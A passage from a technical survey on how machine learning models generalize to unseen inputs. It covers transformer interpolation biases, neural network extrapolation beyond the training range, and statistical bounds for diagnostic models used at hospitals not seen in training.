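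The later work also studies how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a learner is right at every length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) provides such bounds, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute one for C-RASP in general. For a fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. In the worst case, the learner must see at least one example of exponential length. This guarantee also assumes that the true rule is a program in the fragment and that the learner knows an upper limit on the program's size.

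### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree account also becomes less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply two inputs that could each be −1, 0 or 1, among 15 inputs in all. In training, at least one of the two was always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but at a moderate learning rate the transformer settled very close to a function of degree 4:

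$$\tfrac12\,\bigl[x_1(1-x_1)+x_2(1-x_2)+x_1x_2(1+x_1x_2)\bigr]$$

On these inputs, the formula is just a complicated way to write "the smaller of x₁ and x₂". On the missing inputs it compares with the alternatives as follows:

| The two inputs | Right answer | Minimum-degree interpolator | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and −1, in either order | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

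The learned function is closer to the true function everywhere but matches it in only one of the rows. It is much more complex than the linear alternative when written as a polynomial, but as a program it is a single operation, the minimum, which is one of RASP-L's basic operations. This fits the short-program account, though one function is weak evidence.

In another test, with five possible values per input and a constant answer, the transformer did learn the minimum-degree function. Results for random features models are also mixed. When the right answer was always 1 and x₁ was always 1 in training, one model learned 0.6 + 0.4x₁ instead of the minimum-degree function, which is the constant 1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that random features models converge to a function of minimum degree if the random weights are very small, or if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle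 in the complex plane instead of as ordinary numbers. The output of these models in a missing region can therefore depend on how the inputs are encoded.

### Building the structure of the answer into the network

If the default completion is wrong, developers can try to change the inductive bias. Abbe and colleagues did this for a function that adds up 15 products, one for each group of three neighbouring inputs on a circle. In training, the first three inputs were never all −1. On the missing inputs, the minimum-degree interpolator replaces one product, which should be −1, with an expression that equals 7. This gives a mean squared error of 8 over all inputs, and a plain transformer's error was 8.1. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in the output when the inputs were shuffled, which reduced the error to 0.95. The penalty only roughly matched the true function's symmetry,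 since the function keeps its value when the inputs rotate around the circle but not under every shuffle.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed the network itself. In a transformer's attention layers, each position has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers computed with learned weights. The better one position's query matches another's key, the more information flows between them. Ma and colleagues added a mask, a table with one adjustable number for each pair of positions, which raises or lowers the attention that the pair receives:

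$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+\log\sigma(M)\right)$$

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is their length, M is the mask, σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Mask entries start at +20 for pairs that should interact and −20 for all others, which reduces the relative weight of an unwanted pair by a factor of about 485 million. For two-input parity, the mask marks the two relevant inputs as a pair that should interact.

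Ma and colleagues compared this with a standard transformer and with two methods that put the same pattern into the initial query and key weights. The table gives the average accuracy on the missing inputs over five runs:

| Task | Standard | Pattern in the initial weights, two methods | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input parity | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Three-input majority | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |
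| Sum of 15 products on a circle | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |

On the seen inputs, every method scored 100% on parity and majority and between 93% and 100% on the circular sum. On the missing inputs for majority, the standard transformer scored 60%, close to the 50% expected from the minimum-degree function, which has the right sign on half of them. Four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give the same mean and spread. On parity, the standard transformer's squared error implies an average output of about −1.4 at the missing point, which has the wrong sign but is much closer to zero than the −3 that the pure minimum-degree function gives.

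The extra parameters do not explain the improvement, since accuracy on parity was still 0% when the masks started with random numbers or zeros. The pattern also had to be strong. With starting values of ±5 instead of ±20, accuracy on the missing parity inputs was 0%, and with ±10 it averaged 59%.

The same pattern fades when it is placed in the initial weights. At the start of training on parity, it was as accurate in the weights as in the mask. By the tenth pass through the data, it had mostly disappeared from the weights, and its divergence from the initial pattern was about 2.8. The mask's divergence was only 0.05 at the end of training. Training also uses the query and key weights to fit the examples, so steps that improve the fit can disturb the pattern. Once the network fits the seen inputs with the wrong function, the training error does not push the weights back toward the pattern.

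The mask's entries are separate parameters that hardly change during training. The gradient for an entry m contains the factor σ(−m), which is about two billionths when m is +20. When m is −20, that factor is close to 1, but the gradient is still tiny because the attention on the pair is close to zero. So although the mask is adjustable, it acts almost like a fixed constraint. When Ma and colleagues fixed the mask completely, the model scored 80% on parity and matched the adjustable version on the other two tasks.

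On a fourth task, a weighted sum of three two-input products, the mask was less successful. It reduced the mean squared error on the missing inputs from 15.0 to 5.4, but a function that always outputs zero has an error of 4.8.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes "an oracle assumption", because someone has to know which inputs should interact. For the majority task, they also had to know that the minimum-degree solution is wrong, because they identified its pairwise terms and designed the mask to block them. Such knowledge is sometimes available, as in arithmetic, where the rules determine which digits to combine. Masks based on those rules raised accuracy from 7% to 78% on three-digit multiplication after training on only 3% of all such problems, although the remaining problems, used for testing, came from the same distribution as the training data.

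The parity data show how much depends on this knowledge. Parity gives +1 when the two inputs agree, and a logical AND gives +1 only when both inputs are +1. The two rules agree on the three combinations in the training data and differ only at (−1, −1). If the true rule had been AND, the training data and the trained networks would have been the same, but the standard transformer would have scored 100% on the missing inputs and the masked one 0%.

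## A sine curve seen on one interval: extrapolation to larger inputs

When inputs are numbers, such as doses, temperatures or distances, the unseen region is often all values larger than those in the training data. A May 2026 experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* shows how a network can fail there even on a simple curve. The researchers trained a network to compute sin(x) from noise-free examples between −π and π, one full wave, and tested it on the next wave, from π to 3π.

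The network had five hidden layers of 256 units. Its two versions differed only in their input. One received x, and the other received the periodic features sin x and cos x. The error is the average absolute difference between the output and the correct answer, divided by the average absolute value of the correct answer, so a function that always outputs zero has an error of 100%.

| Input to the network | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
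|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The plain network's average error was about 0.99. This is much worse than always predicting zero, which would give an average error of about 0.64, the average size of sin(x).

The second network's task was easy because one of its inputs was already the value it had to predict. Its inputs also repeat every 2π, so every test point has the same input values as some point in the training interval. This helps only if the true function also repeats every 2π.

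### A polynomial that fits almost as well

The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine does not repeat:

$$T(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between −π and π, the polynomial T(x) differs from sin(x) by at most 0.007. At 2π it gives about 11.9 and at 3π about 796, while the sine is 0 at both points. If the polynomial had been the true function, the predictions of the network with periodic features would have been off by 99.8%. A regression method that looks for a short polynomial extrapolated T(x) perfectly, but when it was trained on the sine, its error in the test region was above 9,999%.

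Noise can make the two functions practically indistinguishable on the training interval. Suppose we have n measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the interval is ε. The paper proves that for any method of choosing between them, there is one of the two functions that it identifies correctly with probability at most

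$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and T(x), ε is 0.0016. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 60%, little better than a coin toss. It takes about 42,000 measurements for the limit to reach 95%.

The training data in the experiment had no noise, so a single exact value could have distinguished these two functions. But other functions fit the data perfectly, such as sin(x) + max(0, x − π), which equals the sine everywhere on the training interval and diverges from it at larger x.

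A little data from just outside the interval can help. In 300 trials, the researchers compared two ways of choosing among four sets of features for the sine. Cross-validation on the training interval selected periodic features 244 times and polynomials 56 times, while validation on a thin strip past the boundary selected periodic features every time. For the three adult hospitals, the equivalent might be a few scans of teenagers. But developers in domain generalization do not have such data from the target, and data near the boundary can't reveal changes in the function that occur only further out.

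### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With one input x and one hidden layer, a ReLU network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\;w_i x+b_i)$$

Each unit bends the graph at one point, where wᵢx + bᵢ = 0, and is linear on either side. Past the last bend, the whole function is a straight line. Deeper networks with many inputs divide the input space into a finite number of regions and are linear within each, so they too eventually become linear along any ray from the origin.

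This argument only shows that the network eventually becomes linear, and the last bend could be far beyond the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the slope along any ray approaches a fixed value, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

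A ReLU network that fits the sine well up to π, where the slope is −1, would therefore continue roughly as π − x and give about −6.3 at 3π. A network trained on x² between −3 and 3, where the slope at the right edge is 6, would continue as about 6x − 9. The error is then (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 9,409 at x = 100.

These networks can extrapolate correctly only if the target function is straight along every ray from the origin. Linear functions meet this condition, and so does the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks with suitable settings extrapolated that sum correctly, but the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

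Xu and colleagues prove that if the target is linear and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, the network converges to the right function at any distance as the number of examples grows. The proof again assumes an infinitely wide network. All directions are necessary because a ReLU network can have a different slope along each ray from the origin. If all the examples of y = 3x have positive x, a linear regression would find the right slope for negative x too, but a ReLU network may not. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or never varied in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is one way spurious features do harm. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, some combinations of features are missing.

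### Smooth activations

Many current networks use smooth units instead of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, then measured their outputs outside that interval.

A sigmoid unit flattens out at both ends, so the sigmoid network did too, but only after rising from the 9 it had learned at the edges to about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The tanh units in the sine experiment also flatten. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that tanh and sigmoid networks approach a constant exponentially fast. The speed depends on the learned weights, so the flattening does not have to begin at the edge of the data.

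GELU units, which are common in transformers, are harder to predict. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network grew on both sides, even though a single unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. Of the network's 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and were active far to the right, and 30 had negative weights and were active far to the left. The network ended with slopes of 5.5 and −5.9, so at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Across different widths and random seeds, 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides.

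Both ReLU and GELU networks can roughly fit x² just outside the data, and the GELU network was the closest of the three between −6 and 6. The error becomes large further out.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks that can output any number and have no normalization layers. Kang and colleagues had found that as inputs become more unusual, the outputs of image and text networks often drift towards a constant, the single answer that best fits the training data. This is a safer way to fail in some settings, but the output still doesn't depend on the input.

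A network can also fail to extrapolate a function it is able to represent if the training data doesn't cover enough of that function. ReLU networks learn |x| and extrapolate it with almost no error if the training interval contains the corner at zero. They can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them can't determine where the other forty-seven go.

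### How far strong smoothness reaches

As with the children's scans, ordinary smoothness does not determine how the curve continues. A function that equals sin(x) up to π and sin(x) + e^(−1/(x − π)) afterwards can be differentiated any number of times, even at π, yet at 2π it is 0.73 above the sine.

The ambiguity disappears under the stronger assumption that the function is holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and is differentiable there. The values of such a function on any interval determine it wherever it can be continued. The sine and its Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic, so exact values of either on the training interval would determine the rest. In practice, measurements are noisy and finite in number, and small errors grow quickly outside the interval. For example, the gap between the sine and T(x) grows from an average of 0.0016 on the interval to 796 at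 3π.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, study how far extrapolation can go under this assumption. In the case of one variable, rescale the training interval to run from −1 to 1, and suppose we test up to ±ω. Let ρ measure how far the function extends into the complex plane, and let ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). For the best choice of polynomial of degree n, the error shrinks like n(ζ/ρ)ⁿ, and errors made on the training interval can grow by a factor of up to nζⁿ. If ρ = 4, a polynomial of degree 10 gives the following values, leaving out a constant in the middle column:

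| Tested up to | Approximation error | Growth of errors from the training interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extrapolation) | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1.67 | 0.56 | 590,000 |
| 2.125 | 10 | 10 million |

A higher degree reduces the approximation error in the first three rows but makes noise more damaging. With degree 20, the values in the third row become 0.06 and 70 billion. In the last row, ζ has reached ρ, so no degree is high enough to make the approximation error small.

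The main theorem of Adcock and colleagues covers functions of many variables and limits how much errors grow. It bounds the error at every point of a box larger than the training box, so it holds for any test distribution inside that larger box, even one that never produces a training input. Extending the box slows the rate of learning. For one test function with 32 variables, their formula gives an error that falls roughly as m^(−0.41) with m training examples if the box extends to 1.1 in each direction, and as m^(−0.15) if it extends to 1.2. Halving the error takes about 5 times as much data in the first case and 110 times in the second. At 1.343 the guaranteed rate reaches zero, although the function is well behaved up to 3.

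Actual performance was better than this. The error of a polynomial method still fell with more data when the box extended to 1.8. Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary tanh networks on a formula for the motion of a piston. The measured exponent dropped from 0.44 inside the training box to 0.21 for a box extending to 1.4, so error outside the training box still fell with more data, but more slowly.

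The theorem is one of the few guarantees for an unseen region, but it requires the function to be holomorphic in a large enough region, which the training data cannot confirm. The learning methods in the proofs also use the size of the test box, which is information about the target. The methods in the experiments did not use it, and nobody has yet proved why they work.

### What physical laws add

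Physical laws are the best-known examples of successful extrapolation. Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast a network trained only on smooth fluid flow, which predicts turbulent flow badly, with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both. They attribute the difference to the variety of behaviours that a model's building blocks can produce. In a small test, they combined subnetworks of different depths into one network. Its squared error when extrapolating a sine was 0.08, against 1.17 for a standard network, but it did worse on the tanh function (0.0076 against 0.0018). It also improved forecasts on electricity data, but the improvement almost disappeared at the longest forecasting range. These results are weak support for a general remedy, but they again show that architecture affects how a network continues a curve beyond its training data.

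*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* includes a clearer test with Kepler's third law, which links a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. On a logarithmic scale the law is linear:

$$\log(\text{period})=1.5\log(\text{distance})-0.5\log(\text{mass})+\text{constant}$$

The researchers trained models on 1,881 real planets that orbit within half the Earth-Sun distance of their star, and tested them on 481 planets that orbit further out.

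| Model and inputs | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|
| Network, plain values | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Network, logarithms | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Linear regression, logarithms | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The regression estimated the two exponents as 1.493 and −0.493. With logarithms as inputs, the network did almost as well as the regression on the near planets but failed on the far ones, because nothing made it continue in a straight line with the right slope. The right type of model was therefore needed as well as the right features, and linear regression succeeded because Kepler had already found the form of the law.

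Weather forecasting has a similar gap. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, cite several findings that AI weather models generalize less well than physical models to record-breaking events. The review focuses on a milder assumption, that the extreme values of a quantity follow a particular family of curves. Under this assumption, one can estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record, but the estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape parameter. Suppose the curve starts at a flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second and has a scale of 200. The share of floods above 1,000 that also exceed 2,000 is 0.7% if the shape parameter is 0 and 3.1% if it is 0.2. With few large floods on record, it is hard to tell which value is right.

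### Features and architectures as assumptions

A choice of features or architecture is thus an assumption about the unseen region, and low training error does not show that the assumption is right. Another experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* used a periodic function of two inputs and gave the network periodic features whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error on the training region was 0.004, slightly better than the 0.008 with the correct frequency. Outside that region, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 with the correct frequency and 0.554 with plain inputs, so the slightly wrong features still helped. But for a function of four inputs that all interacted, using periodic features for only some of the inputs was worse than using them for none.

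Pretrained models carry such assumptions too. The forecasting model TimesFM continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, without further training. When its input was the Taylor polynomial, it also predicted a sine, and its error was 99.8%.

The researchers also tested the idea on a real version of the fourth-hospital problem. They trained a network to recognize tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it at another, which stained its samples differently. They compared the original images with four ways of changing the colours:

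| Colours | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 68.2% |
| Same random change to every image | 98.4% | 57.7% |
| Each image standardized separately | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| Corrected with a model of how dyes absorb light | 97.6% | 94.1% |
| Random variation during training | 96.8% | 91.4% |

The last three all assume, in different ways, that differences in overall colour are only weakly related to whether tissue is cancerous. This was evidently a good assumption for the new hospital, where simple standardization worked as well as the physical model. But a developer who chose by accuracy at the training hospitals would have picked the original images, with random recolouring second.

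## A diagnostic model for a hospital it has not seen: guarantees from many domains

In the tissue experiment above, correcting the colours removed most of a 30-point drop in accuracy at one new hospital. How much this should reassure a buyer at another hospital depends on how many hospitals took part and how the developers chose them.

### Tumour detection at five hospitals

The usual test case is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shifts that occur in practice, turned it into a domain generalization problem. The task is to classify whether a 96-by-96-pixel square of tissue contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a square counts as tumour if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32-by-32 area, and the training set has 302,436 squares from 30 slides,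 ten from each of three hospitals. Slides from a fourth hospital are used for validation and slides from the fifth for testing. Half of the squares contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Earlier work on similar images, which *WILDS* cites, suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

Pathologists now have foundation models, large networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve of them with older networks. The foundation models generalized better, but they still lost accuracy when the test images were unlike the training images. The largest models were no better than mid-sized ones.

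These models also pick up which hospital an image came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study in which de Jong and colleagues could predict the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the output of nine out of ten models. This is harmful when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), diagnoses for whole slides generally got worse as the researchers strengthened that correlation.

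Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) scores models on an index that is higher when the images a model treats as similar share a tissue type rather than just a hospital. Fine-tuning raised the index by between 0.05 and 0.37 for every model tested, and the scores converged towards about 0.9. Accuracy in recognizing tissue types hardly changed.

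None of these results gives an error rate for a sixth hospital. The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 squares, but they come from ten slides at a single hospital. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) reports that this hospital was chosen for testing because its images were the most visually distinctive.

### Hospitals as random draws

Most of the theory for generalizing from some hospitals to others assumes that all of them are drawn independently and at random from one population. The fourth hospital in our example may look nothing like the first three, but it must have had the same chance of being chosen for training as they did.

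This assumption lets us infer something about the unseen region. Suppose one hospital in ten treats children. Three randomly drawn hospitals will all be adult hospitals 73% of the time, but with thirty hospitals this happens only 4% of the time. A kind of patient missing from many randomly drawn hospitals is probably absent from most hospitals in the population, so mistakes on such patients can't raise the average error by much, though they can still ruin the results at a children's clinic.

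It also shows why extra patients can't replace extra hospitals. Take a finished classifier that makes no errors at half of all hospitals and has a 20% error rate at the other half. Its average error is 10%. If we estimate this average from n hospitals with m patients each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.01}{n}+\frac{0.08}{mn}$$

The first term comes from differences between hospitals, and the second from chance in which patients each hospital treated. Only the second shrinks when each hospital supplies more patients.

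| Hospitals | Patients per hospital | Total patients | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.7 points |

Sampling 300 patients from 30 hospitals instead of three improves the estimate by 3.6 points, while collecting a thousand times as much data from the original three improves it by 0.2 points.

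### The bound for ordinary training

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a paper they revised in 2024, prove a similar result for a classifier that is still to be trained. Assuming covariate shift, they compare the classifier chosen by ERM with the best one in the hypothesis class, and measure both by their average error over the whole population of hospitals. For typical classes, the expected gap is at most of the order of

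$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

with n domains and m examples from each. The first term reflects overfitting to particular patients, and the second reflects overfitting to particular hospitals. A rich class may contain a function that relies on some quirk the three source hospitals have in common, and no number of patients from those hospitals will expose it.

With three hospitals and 10,000 patients each, the two terms are 0.006 and 0.58, before multiplying by constants that depend on the class. With a million patients each, the first term falls to 0.0006 and the second stays at 0.58. With 300 hospitals and 100 patients each, the total is again 30,000 patients, and the terms are 0.006 and 0.06.

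Gouk and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict a model's complexity more when it has to work at new hospitals than when it only has to work at the ones it was trained on.

They also state a version of the bound that is meant to hold with high probability. Its confidence term depends only on the total number of examples, mn, and is too small. The classifier in the table above has an average error of 10%, but one time in eight it would make no errors at any of three random hospitals, however many patients they supplied. A correct version needs a confidence term that depends on the number of hospitals. The 2026 bound by Wang, Bai and colleagues has one, as does the earlier bound whose confidence term was 0.71 for three hospitals.

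### Why no method has a better rate

Gouk and colleagues show that a method cannot, in general, improve on ERM's rate by using the hospital labels that ERM ignores. They consider the best possible method on the problem that is hardest for it, and their proof combines two extreme cases.

If all hospitals are identical, the training set is an ordinary sample of mn examples, and the usual theory gives a gap of order 1/√(mn) that no method can avoid.

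In the other, each hospital sees only one kind of case, so its m scans are identical. The training set then contains at most n different examples, and the repeated copies add no information, so a gap of order 1/√n is unavoidable.

They repeat the analysis under two stronger assumptions about the hospitals:

| What all hospitals have in common | Gap between ERM and the best function in the class |
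|---|---|
| The labelling rule | 1/√(mn) + 1/√n |
| The labelling rule, and no two hospitals are further apart than σ | 1/√(mn) + σ, or the line above if that is smaller |
| The labelling rule and the support, and no scan is more than ρ times as common at one hospital as at another | ρ/√(mn) + (ρ − 1) × training error |

The entries omit constants. No method has a substantially better rate in the first two settings, or in the third if the training error is close to zero.

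The last row has no 1/√n term. If every kind of patient appears at every hospital and the class contains the true labelling rule, enough data from a single hospital is sufficient. This resembles the earlier bound with the factor B. If the training error stays at 2% and ρ is 5, the extra term is 8 percentage points.

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument. When new domains are reweighted versions of the training domains, ERM, possibly with some added noise, is as good as any method in the worst case.

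These results still leave much room for improvement because they describe the hardest problem in each setting, and real hospitals may be easier in ways that a specialized method can exploit. Extra assumptions, such as causal ones, can also change the results.

The comparison also covers only methods that choose from the same hypothesis class, so developers can still look for a better class. Suppose hospitals differ only in how they stain tissue, and changing the stain never changes the error of any function in the class by more than one percentage point. Then σ is 0.01, and three hospitals may be enough. This limit has to hold for every function in the class, and Gouk and colleagues point out that developers can't use the training data to select the functions that meet it. They can instead build the invariance into the model or learn it from other, unlabelled images.

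### When hospitals disagree about the labels

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a harsher result without assuming that domains share a labelling rule. In its construction, all domains share the same finite set of inputs, so there is no unseen region. But each domain draws its own label for each input at random, and one label may be only slightly more likely than the other. The learner has to find the more common label for each input across domains.

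Suppose 55% of hospitals count a certain borderline kind of scan as pneumonia and 45% do not. One hospital's records show only that hospital's convention, even if they cover a million patients. We would need to ask roughly 270 hospitals to be 95% sure of identifying the majority convention.

With E training domains and a class of VC dimension V, the worst-case gap from the best possible classifier is at least on the order of √(V/E), even with unlimited data from every domain. Halving the gap takes four times as many domains. The theorem applies only when there are at least V domains, and its constant is unspecified, so it does not give the number of hospitals a particular model needs.

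Wang, Wu and Zhang also experimented on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. The images were coloured so that colour predicted the label to a different degree in each training domain and not at all in the test domain. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no classifier could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy.

| Training domains | Accuracy of ERM in the test domain |
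|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% |
| 48 | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few extra domains. Each domain also added training examples, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more domains from that of more data. It is also a favourable case, since the domains differed only in a single number, which the researchers drew at random.

### How many test hospitals are enough

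A simpler kind of guarantee for a finished model needs no hypothesis class and no assumption about the labelling rule. To obtain it, evaluators choose a pass mark, such as an error below 10%, and test the model at randomly drawn hospitals that had no part in its development.

Suppose it passes at all four test hospitals. If a share q of all hospitals would fail it, the chance of four passes is (1 − q)⁴. This is 5% when

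$$q = 1-0.05^{1/4}\approx 0.53$$

So at 95% confidence, the model could still fail at up to 53% of hospitals. To lower that limit to 10%, it would have to pass at 29 hospitals with no failures. A limit of 5% would take 59 hospitals, and 1% would take 299. If one failure is allowed, the 5% limit would take 93 hospitals.

Each hospital needs enough labelled patients to show reliably whether the model passes, but more than that do not help. The hospitals must also be chosen at random. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a hospital picked because it is the most unusual in a collection, even though a pass there might be more reassuring than a pass at a typical one.

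Developers need more hospitals if they also use them to choose the model. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate classifiers and pick one that passes at every hospital tested. A candidate that fails at more than 5% of hospitals has less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing at n random ones, but up to 1,000 such candidates could now pass by chance. Keeping the probability that any of them does so below 5% takes 194 hospitals instead of 59.

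### The domain shattering dimension

Most hypothesis classes are infinite, so counting candidates this way doesn't work. The VC dimension solves this problem for patients, and Dwork, Hu and Shao define a counterpart for hospitals, the domain shattering dimension.

With a pass mark of 30% error and a margin of 5 percentage points, a set of hospitals is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, the class contains a function whose error is below 25% at every hospital in the first group and above 30% at every hospital in the second. For two hospitals, this takes four functions: one that does well at both, one that does well only at the first, one only at the second, and one that does badly at both. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. This definition is the same as that of the VC dimension, with hospitals in place of scans and good or bad performance in place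 of labels.

Their method chooses the function with the lowest error at its worst source hospital. If some function in the class beats the pass mark by more than the margin at every hospital, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of hospitals at which the chosen function fails is at most of the order of

$$\frac{g\,\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where g is the domain shattering dimension and n the number of source hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a lower bound that nearly matches, although they have to add a few artificial domains and use a slightly stricter pass mark.

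The bound shrinks roughly like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of Gouk and colleagues, because some function is assumed to pass at every hospital. Under that assumption, one failure is enough to rule a function out, whereas without it even the best function may fail at some hospitals.

The dimension g is at most on the order of the VC dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin. Any class that can be learned from enough patients at one hospital can therefore also be learned across hospitals, in this sense, from enough hospitals. For a large neural network, this upper bound is far too high to be useful. The true value of g could be much lower, and it is at most 1 if each function has nearly the same error at every hospital. But Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that g is generally difficult to compute, so developers can't easily work out how many hospitals they need.

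Their goal also changes whether ERM is a good choice. Suppose the class has two functions. One has an error of 30% at every hospital, and the other has no errors at half of the hospitals and 50% at the rest. ERM chooses the second because its average error is only 25%, which leaves half of the hospitals with a classifier no better than a coin toss. The new method chooses the first, so a buyer who cares about the worst hospitals has a reason to prefer it. This doesn't contradict the results of Gouk and colleagues, which are about average error.

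### Source hospitals that are not random draws

Training data tend to come from well-funded research hospitals, while the places that most need a diagnostic model may be small and remote. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that hospitals are drawn at random and lets an adversary choose both the source hospitals and the target.

An absolute guarantee is impossible because the target might be completely different from every source. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu instead ask for a classifier that does about as well as the evidence from the sources allows.

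They set a maximum error β, say 10%. Each source hospital eliminates every function in the class that exceeds it there, and the functions that pass at every source are the survivors. At least one function must have an error of at most α, which is smaller than β, at all the sources. It does not have to do well at the target. The learned classifier f̂ must then satisfy, for every possible target T,

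$$\mathrm{err}_T(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\ \text{survives}}\mathrm{err}_T(f)+\varepsilon$$

where ε is a small allowance. Any survivor meets this condition automatically, so the work lies in finding one.

Suppose three functions survive, and their errors at the rural hospital would be 5%, 20% and 60%. The guarantee is then an error of at most 60% plus ε, which is worse than tossing a coin. The developers cannot use the source data to pick out the first function, because all three passed at every source hospital. If data from another source hospital eliminated the third function, the guarantee would improve to 20% plus ε.

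A majority vote of the three would do better here. The vote is wrong about a patient only when at least two of the models are, and at least one of those must be one of the first two, so its error is at most 25%. But if two of the survivors had been wrong about the same 60% of patients, the vote would have been wrong about them too. The developers can't tell these cases apart without labels from the target. For the same reason, they can't calculate the 60% or the 20%, so they can't give the rural hospital an error rate.

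### What it costs to find a survivor

Finding a survivor can take a lot of data. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that for k source hospitals and a class of VC dimension d, the total number of labelled patients needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;k\,\bigl(d+\log(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

The factor k is there because a function may fail at just one hospital. In the hardest examples, each hospital has its own large group of functions that exceed the limit only there. To eliminate them all, the learner has to collect a full-sized sample from every hospital.

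The learner needs less data if functions are allowed to fail at a small share γ of the sources, such as 1%. The factor k then becomes roughly 1/γ, so for a fixed γ the total is of order d instead of dk. A random selection of sources will reveal any function that fails at more than 1% of them, so the learner no longer needs data from every hospital.

At 1%, however, the constant is about 100, and the change makes no difference to small collections. With fewer than 100 hospitals, 1% is less than one hospital, so no failures are allowed. The last two columns show the factor that replaces k in the lower bound on the number of patients:

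| Source hospitals | Failures allowed at 1% | Factor with no failures allowed | Factor with 1% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 99 |

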